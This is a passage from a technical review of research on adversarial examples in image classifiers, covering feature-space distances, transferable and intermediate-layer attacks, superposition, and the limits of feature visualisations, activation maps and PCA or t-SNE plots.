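From the same measurements, Yousefzadeh concludes that an image whose features lie very close to a decision boundary is probably adversarial, and uses this as a rule for detecting attacks. The attacked version of every test image was closer to a boundary than to the training-set hull. It was also closer to a boundary than any unaltered training or test image was, so a single distance threshold caught all the attacks.

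Yousefzadeh tested the rule only on attacks that stop at the boundary, as DeepFool is designed to do. An attacker who knows the rule can continue past the boundary, as PGD does when it keeps raising the loss until its steps run out. Yousefzadeh acknowledges that adversarial examples may exist far from the boundaries. In CaffeNet, feature matching had already placed altered images next to a guide image in feature space, so they should be about as far from the boundary as the guide is. Given the trouble with small pictures, it is uncertain whether this would work on his network without visibly changing the image.

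### Transfer to other networks

An attack transfers if an image computed on one network, the source network, also fools another network whose weights the attacker has not used. Early feature-matching attacks transferred poorly. Other networks misclassified 54 per cent of the images that Sabour and colleagues computed on one source network, including any they would have misclassified without the attack, and they rarely chose the guide's class.

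Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, got much better results on CIFAR-10 by choosing the layer carefully and smoothing the gradients over successive steps. For each original image, they picked a target class at random. From 100 stored images of that class, they chose the one whose features were farthest from the original's, then changed the original to move its features toward those of the chosen image.

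The attack was computed on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-50, two standard networks. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, a fairly generous cap of about 18 of 255 brightness steps. ResNet-50 misclassified 91.4 per cent of the pictures, close to the 90 per cent expected from random guessing among ten classes. This error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than with the best of three attacks on the output, and the share of pictures classified as the target class was 32.6 points higher.

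Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that different networks arrange the classes in similar directions from one another. This is the most favourable transfer result for the hull account, because moving an image toward a wrong class in one network's features made another network predict that same class. But the target was a single distant image, not the nearest part of a hull, and they report no random target at the same distance. The follow-up *Transferable Perturbations* (2020) models the distribution of each class's features at each layer, and so aims at the class as a whole, though a region where features are likely is not a convex hull.

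Other attacks improve transfer to other models without using a target class. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), Huang, Katsman and colleagues started from a finished adversarial example and measured how it had changed the activations of a middle layer. They then searched for a new image, within the same limit on pixel changes, that changed those activations as much as possible in the same direction. The method moves features away from their original values and uses no hull or target image.

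The experiments used each of four CIFAR-10 networks as the source and measured the accuracy of the other three on the altered images. Compared with a strong momentum-based attack, the method lowered that accuracy by a further 3 to 10 percentage points. For example, GoogLeNet's accuracy on images made with ResNet-18 fell from 45.1 to 37.7 per cent. Compared with the Carlini–Wagner attack, the further drop was 26 to 52 points, but that attack looks for the smallest change that fools the source network, so it left much of the permitted change unused.

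The best layer was usually not the last one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the direction of the original attack agrees better in later layers with a direction that fools many networks at once. But they also suggest that in the very last layers, the source network's own boundaries are flatter than the boundaries that networks share, so a straight push fits the source network too closely. When they inserted extra layers near the end of ResNet-18, transfer declined less if those layers were nonlinear, as this explanation predicts. The gains therefore come largely from layers where the convexity proof does not apply.

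*Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) attributes the success of intermediate-layer attacks to the tendency of images that are farther apart in a middle layer to have outputs that are farther apart. On this view, how far an attack moves the image's middle-layer features from those of the original matters, regardless of direction.

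Many attacks now weight features by importance. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, describes several that use averaged gradients to find the features that identify the object and then suppress them. Luo and Ge (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, argue that such weights mostly capture the meaning of an image and neglect texture and edges, which convolutional networks also use. They compute the weights from images after mixing both their pixels and their frequencies, and report better transfer on ImageNet. These attacks suppress features of the correct class without controlling which wrong class the classifier chooses.

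### Attacks on defended networks

Targeting intermediate features also helps against networks trained to resist adversarial examples, though less than the headline figures suggest. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) keeps the defended network fixed and trains a small linear classifier on the activations of each intermediate block. The attack then changes the image to increase a loss that combines the output of one of these classifiers with the network's own output. The most vulnerable block was usually the second to last.

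The tests covered 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10, and each pixel value could change by at most about 8 brightness steps. The table gives the percentage accuracy for six of them. AutoAttack, the standard of comparison, combines several attacks, none of which uses intermediate features.

| Defence | Reported by its developers | Under AutoAttack | Under LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
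| TRADES | 56.4 | 53.1 | 52.9 |
| Neural level sets | 79.7 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 78.7 | 13.4 | 11.1 |
| Manifold regularization | 77.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Polytope conformity loss | 32.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Accuracy under LAFEAT was as much as 77 percentage points lower than the developers' own figures, but AutoAttack had already revealed nearly all of that gap. Across the 20 networks, LAFEAT lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.3 points more than AutoAttack did. Its strongest version needed up to 100,000 passes through the network per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack, but a version with 6,000 passes still lowered accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack on every network.

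Yu and colleagues measured how much using intermediate features strengthened their attack on a network they had adversarially trained themselves. The network's accuracy under attack was 41.21 per cent without intermediate features and 41.05 per cent with them. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the features therefore added almost nothing to a well-designed attack on the output.

The last row of the table, the defence by Mustafa and colleagues, is more directly relevant to hulls because it gives each class a separate convex polytope. The network lost almost all its accuracy under both attacks, and LAFEAT found the network's weakest point in an earlier block, the sixth from the end.

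## Activation measurements during attacks

Most attackers aim only for a wrong label, so researchers have to measure where the features end up. They record the network's activations before and during an attack. The simplest comparison is the distance, at each layer, from the image's activations to those of each class. Layers differ in size and scale, so a distance that is large in one layer may be small in another.

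Another method is a linear probe, a small classifier that uses one layer's activations to estimate whether an image shows a concept, such as "sphere". It computes v · h + c, where h is the activation vector and v and c are learned from labelled examples, and converts the result to a probability.

Researchers can also project the change in last-hidden-layer features onto the class directions, the weight vectors wₖ. The projection wₖ · (f(x′) − f(x)) equals the change in the score of class k. In the earlier two-feature classifier, the class directions are (2, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B. The shift from (3, 1) to (2, 2) has projections of −2 and +2, which take the scores from 6 and 2 to 4 and 4. Every successful attack raises the wrong class's score relative to the right one, so such projections are not evidence for the hull account.

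### Distances to the right and the wrong class

In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) measured the activations of attacked images in three small networks. A fully connected network and a convolutional network classified MNIST digits, and a deeper convolutional network classified CIFAR-10 images with 87.2 per cent accuracy. The attacked images came from four untargeted attacks. PGD limits the largest change to any pixel, while the other three each try to minimise a different quantity: the number of changed pixels, the total size of the changes, or their Euclidean length.

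They also added random noise to the original of each attacked image, matching the size of the attack's perturbation. They then measured the average distance from the original, attacked and noisy versions to the training images of the correct class, the class the network wrongly chose, and the remaining classes.

Attacked images moved closer to the wrong class in the later layers, while their distance from the correct class slowly grew. The original images were already closer to the eventual wrong class than to the other wrong classes, so untargeted attacks probably tend to push an image into the nearest wrong class.

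The noisy versions test whether any pixel change of that size would have the same effect. Pócoš and colleagues plot the distances for these versions but give no numbers and draw no conclusion from them. Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about hulls, because random noise probably moves the features less than an attack that changes the pixels by the same amount.

Pócoš and colleagues took images of one class that the network had misclassified as a particular other class, and found their nearest neighbours at different layers among the training images of those two classes. After PGD, almost all the neighbours in the later layers came from the wrong class. After the attacks that minimise the sum or the Euclidean length of the changes, most of the neighbours often came from the correct class, even near the last hidden layer. In these networks, an image can therefore be misclassified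 without being closer to the wrong class than to the right one.

The attacks' stopping rules may explain this difference. PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, while the others seek the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image, or stop once they find one that does. On CIFAR-10, PGD's changes were about seven times as long as those of the attack that minimises Euclidean length. But length alone can't explain the difference, because the attack that minimises the number of altered pixels made even longer changes, and its images had only slightly more neighbours from the wrong class than from the right one.

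They also measured distances to convex hulls, approximating each class by the hull of the training images nearest to the attacked image. To make layers comparable, they expressed the attacked image's activations at each layer as a weighted average of nearby training activations, then applied the same weights to the pixels of those training images. The blended image usually got closer to the wrong class's hull with each successive layer. Of these measurements, this one supports the hull account most directly, but the distances are in pixel space, and a blend can be close to a hull there without its features being close to the corresponding hull in feature space.

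Finally, they generated noise patterns that the networks classified with at least 95 per cent confidence. In the MNIST networks, the activations of attacked images mixed with those of real test images, but the activations of the noise patterns stayed almost completely separate. A network can therefore be highly confident in a class even when the input's features do not resemble those of real images.

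### Distance ratios on ImageNet

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made similar measurements on a much larger scale. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they computed ten attacked versions, aimed at the ten classes that three networks jointly considered least likely. They used two ratios to describe where the features went in the last convolutional layer:

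r₁ = (average distance from the attacked image to its original class) / (average distance between images of that class)

r₂ = (average distance from the attacked image to the target class) / (average distance between images of the two classes)

An unaltered image would score about 1 on both.

| Network | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ after adversarial training | r₂ after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
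| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The attacked images moved away from their own class and toward the target. But the ratios have different denominators, so they don't show which class was nearer after the attack. In VGG-16, the target was nearer only if the average distance between images of the two classes was less than about 1.7 times the average distance between images of the same class.

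A move toward the centre of all the data could also lower r₂. If a layer has many dimensions and the classes are equally spread out and equally far apart, a point at the overall average has an r₂ of about 0.71 for every class. Distances to non-target classes could rule this out, but Dong and colleagues don't report any.

They also fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and measured how typical an image's features were of the class the network predicted. This measure separated attacked images from real ones with a score of 0.82 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the attacked images' features had moved toward the target class but were often unusual for it.

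The adversarial training also penalized the distance between an image's features before and after an attack. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from below 1 per cent to between 41 and 46 per cent, and both ratios moved closer to 1. These images were computed to attack the networks as they were before this training, so a new attack on the trained networks might move the features farther.

### Concept probes on a lemon

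Distances combine everything a layer represents into one number, while probes can track a single property. In a small exploratory experiment, researchers trained probes for simple colours and shapes on CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. They added a classifier for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables, then used repeated FGSM steps to change its label for a lemon to "tomato".

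In the last layer, the output of the probe for "ovaloid", the shape of a lemon, gradually fell during the attack, while the output of the probe for "sphere" rose. The "sphere" output did not change in the first layer or in a middle layer. When the target was "banana", the output of the probe for "yellow", a colour lemons and bananas share, stayed the same throughout.

These results fit the idea that an attack adds features of the wrong class and removes features of the right one. But the "ovaloid" probe was trained on pictures in which shape and kind of fruit go together, so it may partly detect lemons. An attack that lowers the evidence for "lemon" would then lower the probe's output too, even if the network's representation of shape stayed the same. The lack of change in early layers is also weak evidence, because the "sphere" probe was less accurate there. The experimenters were not fully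 confident that their probes measured the intended concepts.

Dong and colleagues found a similar problem in single units. One unit in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in real photographs, but in attacked photographs its activation depended more on the predicted class than on what was in the picture. It responded to various objects that the network misclassified as birds, but not to birds that the network misclassified as something else.

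### Useful patterns that people ignore

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that photographs contain faint patterns that really predict the class, and that networks learn them because training rewards any pattern that helps. This would explain why a nearly invisible change can carry so much evidence for another class.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature φ is useful if the average of y · φ(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

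Suppose an image has two pixels, the first equal to y and the second to 0.01y, where y is the class label, +1 or −1. After scaling, the features are φ₁ = x₁ and φ₂ = 100x₂, and both predict the class perfectly. An attacker may change each pixel by 0.02. For an image with y = +1, φ₁ falls from 1 to 0.98, but φ₂ falls from 1 to −1. A classifier that adds the two features gets −0.02 instead of 2 and chooses the wrong class. A person who sees only the first pixel would barely notice the change.

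To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for every training image, changed the image slightly until an ordinary network predicted that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the results are mislabelled pictures, such as dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. The table gives the new network's accuracy in per cent. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

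| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Attacked images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Attacked images, one fixed new label per class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The network learned to recognise real cats from pictures that didn't look like cats. With random labels, the attack may also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, which could help the network. The experiment in the last row controls for this by giving every dog the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible shape would learn to call dogs by that label and do worse than chance on the test. The network reached 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 per cent.

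They got a similar result when they used feature matching to alter unrelated images so that their last-layer features matched those of training images, and gave them the training images' labels. A network trained on the altered images classified real ones well. The change that moves an image's features toward those of another class therefore carries information that other networks can use. This supports the idea that attacks add wrong-class features, but it doesn't require the features to come near a class hull, since a feature can predict the class well at points far outside the hull.

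Not every adversarial example contains such information. Ilyas and colleagues cite a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who built attacks designed not to transfer and found that a network could not learn the classes from them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call such attacks "adversarial bugs" in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. To identify these bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If an attack barely changes the average output of these copies, it probably exploits a quirk of the original network rather than a pattern in the data.

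On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the permitted pixel change was small. With larger changes, most attacks used predictive features. The two kinds also reacted differently to small rotations, crops and colour changes. After these changes, 95 per cent of ordinary PGD images kept the target label, while 86 per cent of images designed not to transfer returned to their original label. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum, so an explanation based on useful features can cover many attacks but not all.

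### Class directions that overlap

The theory of non-robust features locates the cause in the data. Another theory locates it in how networks store what they learn. A layer with d units has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, and researchers call this arrangement superposition. Suppose the activations are a sum of feature directions vᵢ of length 1, each multiplied by its strength aᵢ. Reading off feature j then gives

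vⱼ · h = aⱼ + (sum over all other features i of aᵢ vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum in brackets is interference. It is usually small because most features are absent from any one image, but an attacker can activate many features together so that their interference adds up.

If three classes have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, such as A = (1, 0), B = (−½, 0.87) and C = (−½, −0.87), the dot product of any two is −½. An image with one unit of evidence for A has the features (1, 0) and scores of 1 for A and −½ each for B and C. Adding 0.8 units of evidence for B raises B's score by 0.8 and lowers the other two by 0.4 each, which gives scores of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and −0.9 for C.

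This interference doesn't yet make the classifier vulnerable. Evidence for C lowers the scores of A and B equally, so it can't help B overtake A. The class with the most evidence always has the highest score.

With a fourth class, however, an attacker can make the classifier choose B without adding any evidence for B. If A, B, C and D are placed at right angles around a circle, A is opposite C and B is opposite D. A's score is then the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and B's is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. An image with evidence of 1 for A, 0.8 for B and none for C or D belongs to A. If an attacker adds 0.3 units of evidence for C, A's score drops to 0.7 and the classifier chooses B, which scores 0.8, although the image still has more evidence for A than for any other class.

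### Toy models and a vision transformer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on a task where the input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes and the right answer is the class with the largest total. One linear layer compresses the input into m numbers, and another turns these into k scores. The right answer can be recalculated after any change to the input, so it is clear whether an attack has really fooled the network.

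For such a network, the most efficient attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, where s is the original class and t is the target. PGD's changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction. This match is weak evidence about superposition, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient, which PGD follows whether or not the class directions overlap.

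Varying the amount of superposition gives much stronger evidence. When m equalled k, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With m fixed at 2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 per cent for two classes to 75.8 for four, 31.0 for six and 11.1 for eight.

Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer from one network to another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and tested whether attacks computed on one also worked on another. When the evidence for different classes was independent, the class directions were arranged differently in each network and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When all the classes were correlated in a circular pattern, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 per cent transferred.

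They then ran experiments on images with a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. They inserted a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions before the last layer and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. For each successful attack, they used the gradients to estimate how much the pixel change changed each class's score, and compared this with the overlap between that class's direction and w_t − w_s. They left out the original and target classes, for which agreement is guaranteed.

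| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

In a narrow bottleneck, the overlaps predict well which other classes' scores an attack will raise or lower. In one example, an attack that caused a truck to be classified as a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses.

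Part of this correlation follows from the number of dimensions. Any successful shift must point at least partly along w_t − w_s. If its direction were otherwise random, its average cosine with w_t − w_s would be 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. The measured correlations in the three narrower bottlenecks are higher than this rough baseline, but the baseline also falls as the bottleneck widens.

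The last column is a bigger problem for the theory. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions removed most of the overlap between class directions, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent. Overlap in the last layer therefore affects attacks on this network but isn't the main reason they succeed. Superposition in earlier layers may still matter, since the experiment did not control it.

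Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In the two-pixel example, the two features are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, yet a tiny change still fools the classifier. The example of three directions at 120 degrees qualifies the claim that superposition is sufficient, because it shows that some arrangements cause interference that an attacker can't use.

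### Changing robustness to see what happens to superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relation between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them, and an attack's success is measured by how much it worsens the reconstruction. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the network packs into the 20 units. They trained 30 networks with different degrees of feature rarity and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition.

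They then trained such networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were more robust and had less superposition. In the pair they compared closely, the adversarially trained network had about half the average interference of the other. Vulnerability also depended on how features were arranged. It dipped when features were stored in opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

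Gorton and Lewis could change only robustness in ResNet-18, a real image network, because no one knows how to directly set the amount of superposition in such a network. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features while using only a few at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They know of no other explanation, but adversarial training might also make activations simpler in ways unrelated to superposition.

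PGD raised the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage of ResNet-18 from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks activate many interfering features. FGSM raised it only to 128. An autoencoder might also use more features for any unusual input, and Gorton and Lewis did not compare the attacks with random noise.

Stevinson and colleagues compared attacks with random noise in a preliminary test using sparse autoencoders on CLIP. They selected images that the network classified correctly before an attack but not after it. When they added random noise instead, the network still classified 98 per cent of the images correctly. They then replaced the attacked images' activations in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This restored the correct label for only 1 to 2 per cent of the images in earlier layers and 11 per cent in the last layer. The reconstructions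 therefore preserved most of what caused the errors, although the test doesn't identify which features were responsible.

### What correlations can establish without intervention

Observing activations can refute the claim that errors require the features to be closer to the wrong class. If an image is misclassified while most of its neighbours belong to the correct class, it is a counterexample. But observation alone can't establish that approaching a hull causes an error, because an attack changes distances, probe outputs and scores together.

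Simple algebra can separate these effects in the last hidden layer, because the features there can move in many directions without changing any score. When the scores are fixed, the distance to a hull does not affect the prediction, even if it correlates strongly with errors.

Later layers may respond when an earlier layer's activations move toward a wrong class's hull, but researchers have to intervene to test this. They could shift an image's activations toward the hull, run the rest of the network and compare the result with that of a random shift of the same length. They could also undo only the part of an attack that points toward the hull and check whether the right label returns. For the lemon, the equivalent test would be to restore the "ovaloid" direction during the attack. Dong and colleagues removed single units to find which ones influenced a prediction. For a bird that the network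 mistook for a moving van, one of the most influential units responded to birds. This identifies a unit that affects the output, but doesn't test whether the distance to a hull affects it.

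## What feature visualisations, activation maps and projections can show

Many papers use pictures to explain adversarial examples. Researchers can't view a vector of 512 or 4,096 features directly, so they turn it into an image, a heat map or a point in a scatter plot. How much the picture shows about convex hulls depends on how they computed it.

### Images that excite a unit or a class

Feature visualisation searches for an image that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the basic method. It starts from random noise and repeats the step

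x ← x + η · ∇ₓa(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation and η is a small step size. To visualise a class, a(x) is the score of that class. This is essentially a targeted pixel attack without a budget, and it has similar results. When the search started from noise and maximised the "bell pepper" score in CaffeNet, it ended in a fine-grained pattern that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would recognise. A search that starts from a photograph can easily end in an adversarial example.

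To get recognisable pictures, researchers subtract a penalty from a(x), such as one for large differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur and shift the image between steps. They can also search the codes of a generator trained to draw realistic images. The pictures look much better, but they partly reflect the penalty or the generator. With simple penalties, the search often produces several pieces of bell pepper scattered across the image, so the network may have learned the whole shape or only details such as shiny green skin. A generator that draws whole peppers would hide this uncertainty about what the network learned.

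Nguyen and colleagues describe two more limitations. A unit may respond to several kinds of picture, as one CaffeNet unit does to human and lion faces, but searches from different starting points often end in similar images. Maximising the score for "hartebeest" also tends to raise the score for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, and the impala score can end up higher. An image that maximises a class's score may therefore lie outside that class's decision region.

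### Recovering an image from its features

Feature inversion starts from a feature vector and searches for an image that produces it. It uses the same procedure as feature matching, but to see what the features contain. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They changed one photograph until its last-layer features came close to those of another. The result often still looked like the first photograph with the ordinary network, but it resembled the second with the adversarially trained one, even when the search started from noise or the target belonged to a class not in the training data.

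They then limited the Euclidean length of the pixel change. In the ordinary network, a small change was enough to bring the features close to the target. In the adversarially trained network, the change had to be much larger than those the network had been trained to resist.

Feature visualisation showed the same contrast. Engstrom and colleagues generated images to maximise single features of the last hidden layer, without penalties or blurring. The images from the ordinary network usually looked meaningless, but in the adversarially trained network a given feature produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the feature most strongly also contained that pattern.

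These pictures show single features, whereas a class direction wₖ combines all 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. If the most heavily weighted features respond to visible patterns, a shift along wₖ probably requires visible changes to the image. But small changes in many features can add up to a large change in the score. The inversion results are stronger evidence because they concern the whole feature vector. They suggest that when an image's features reach another class's hull in an adversarially trained network, the image tends to look like that class, so it is not an adversarial example.

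Engstrom and colleagues also inverted points on the straight segment between two images' features. The resulting images changed gradually from one to the other, without the double-exposure effect of blending pixels. If both original images are training images of the same class, the segment lies in that class's hull. In such a network, the features of an image can therefore come close to points inside the hull, whereas no input produced those points in the earlier network with a single input.

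### How reliable feature visualisations are

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how they process photographs. One method adds a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to donuts. An extra classifier E outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during a visualisation. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

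A = max(D − kE, 0) + max(F − k(1 − E), 0)

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During a visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced every unit of the last layer in this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

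Their second method needs no classifier and relies on the fact that visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. They added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

The score at a weighted average of feature vectors cannot exceed the highest score among them, so if a visualisation scores higher for a class than every training image does, its features must lie outside the training-set hull. In the earlier two-feature example, class B has the score 2f₂ and training images with the features (0, 3), (1, 4) and (1, 3), so no point in its hull scores above 8. A search that ends at (0, 20), far from the hull, reaches a score of 40. The visualisation of a class can therefore show features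 that are further along the class direction than those of any training image.

These manipulations require control over the network, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this may rarely be plausible, so they also examined an unmodified GoogLeNet. For each class, they compared the activations from a visualisation with those from photographs in every layer. In the first two thirds of the layers, photographs of a class were about as different from that class's visualisation as from photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation need not reproduce the colours and edges that early layers respond to, but the mismatch extended to layers that respond to parts of objects.

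They also proved that a function's maximum and minimum, and where they occur, reveal little about its other values. Suppose one unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ from two pixels between 0 and 1, and another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both have their maximum, 1, at (1, 1) and their minimum, 0, at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. A visualisation therefore does not determine the weights, even for a linear unit.

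The proof rules out a general guarantee, but visualisations may still be informative in particular networks. For example, Engstrom and colleagues found patterns that appeared in both visualisations and test photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

### Class activation maps

A class activation map shows how much each area of an image contributes to the score of a class. The last convolutional layer produces one grid of activations, or feature map, for each of its features. Many networks average each grid to get the feature vector f(x) and then apply the linear last layer. If Aⱼ(p) is the activation of feature j at position p, the map for class k is

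Mₖ(p) = wₖ₁A₁(p) + wₖ₂A₂(p) + …

The average of Mₖ(p) over all positions is the score of class k without its constant bₖ. Software enlarges the grid and lays it over the image as a heat map. Grad-CAM, a more general version, computes the weights from gradients and removes negative values from the map. In a network of this kind, the map is otherwise the same up to scale.

Shukla and Banerjee used activation maps for four CIFAR-10 images of class 0 (airplanes, in the usual numbering). They report that the original and altered versions of the images look alike, but that the maps of the two versions highlight complementary areas. They interpret this as a clear separation between the versions in feature space.

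But averaging removes the information about position, so the maps cannot show such a separation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on the left half of an image and 0 on the right, and an altered image reverses this. The two maps highlight opposite halves, but the average is 2 in both cases. If the other features stay the same, f(x) and its distance to each hull do not change.

Each pair of maps also compares two classes, the one the classifier predicted and the attack's target. Different classes have different weights, so their maps can highlight different areas even in the same unaltered image. Separating the effect of the attack from the effect of the class requires maps of both classes for both the original and the altered image.

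The maps may also be very coarse. Shukla and Banerjee enlarged the images to 64 × 64 pixels, and a standard ResNet-18 reduces an image of that size to a 2 × 2 grid in its last convolutional layer. If they used that layer, each heat map was enlarged from only four numbers.

### Tracing a panda that became a monkey

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents AEVis, a visual tool for following an attack through the feature maps of many layers. Its main example is a picture of a panda that a network classified as a monkey after a nearly invisible change.

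The tool first looks for a datapath, which is the smallest set of units, along with their connections, that preserves the network's predictions. It does this for the original panda, the altered panda and ordinary pictures of monkeys. Because many units have similar roles, more than one set may be enough. Cao and colleagues therefore require the datapaths to share feature maps where possible, so that accidental differences do not hide the real ones.

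The datapaths of the original and altered panda images diverged at one layer, and from another layer onward the altered panda's datapath merged with the monkeys'. The user can trace a unit's activation back to the units in earlier layers that contributed to it. In the altered image, a feature map failed to detect the outline of the panda's ear, so a later feature map did not detect the ear. The network also detected a monkey's face where there was none.

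Like the lemon experiment, this fits the idea that an attack replaces evidence for the right class with evidence for the wrong one. A datapath shows that a set of units is enough for the prediction, but not that every unit is necessary. The missing ear would be a cause of the error if restoring its activations also restored the "panda" label. The comparison also doesn't involve hulls, since two images can share the same important units while their feature vectors are far apart.

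### PCA and t-SNE plots

Scatter plots show many feature vectors at once. A PCA plot keeps only the two directions of greatest variation, as Shukla and Banerjee's hull method does, so it can lose a difference that separates the classes perfectly.

A two-dimensional PCA plot can show two classes overlapping even when their convex hulls are disjoint. For example, class A might have training images at (0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (4, 4, 0), and class B might have images at the same points, except that their third feature is 1. The hulls are parallel squares 1 apart, so the third feature alone separates the classes. The variance is 4 for each of the first two features and only 0.25 for the third, so PCA drops the third and the two squares coincide in the plot.

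If the projections of two complete hulls are disjoint, the hulls are disjoint too, because any point they shared would also appear in both projections. An overlap in a PCA plot is no evidence that the hulls overlap, since disjoint hulls can have overlapping projections.

A point's position in the plot can be just as misleading. The point (2, 2) is in the middle of both plotted squares. Inverse PCA gives it the average value of the third feature, ½, so it becomes (2, 2, ½), which lies in neither hull. Shukla and Banerjee illustrate their hull method with plots in which a digit moves from the hull of the 9s toward that of the 4s. In such a plot, a code can appear to enter the target hull while remaining outside it in the original eight dimensions.

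The method t-SNE is not a projection, so it lacks even the one-sided guarantee of PCA. It first turns the distances between feature vectors into similarities pᵢⱼ, which are high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant pairs. It then scatters the points in a plane, computes similarities qᵢⱼ from their distances there, and moves the points to reduce

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE minimises a sum that mainly penalises placing close neighbours far apart. It scales the similarities around each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. A tight group and a loose one can therefore look equally large. Once two groups are far apart, the similarities between them are almost zero whatever the distance, so the width of the gap in the plot has little meaning. Angles are unreliable too, because rotating one of two well-separated groups hardly changes the sum. t-SNE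 also does not preserve weighted averages. The midpoint of two feature vectors may land far from the segment between them in the plot, so a hull drawn around plotted points does not correspond to the hull in feature space.

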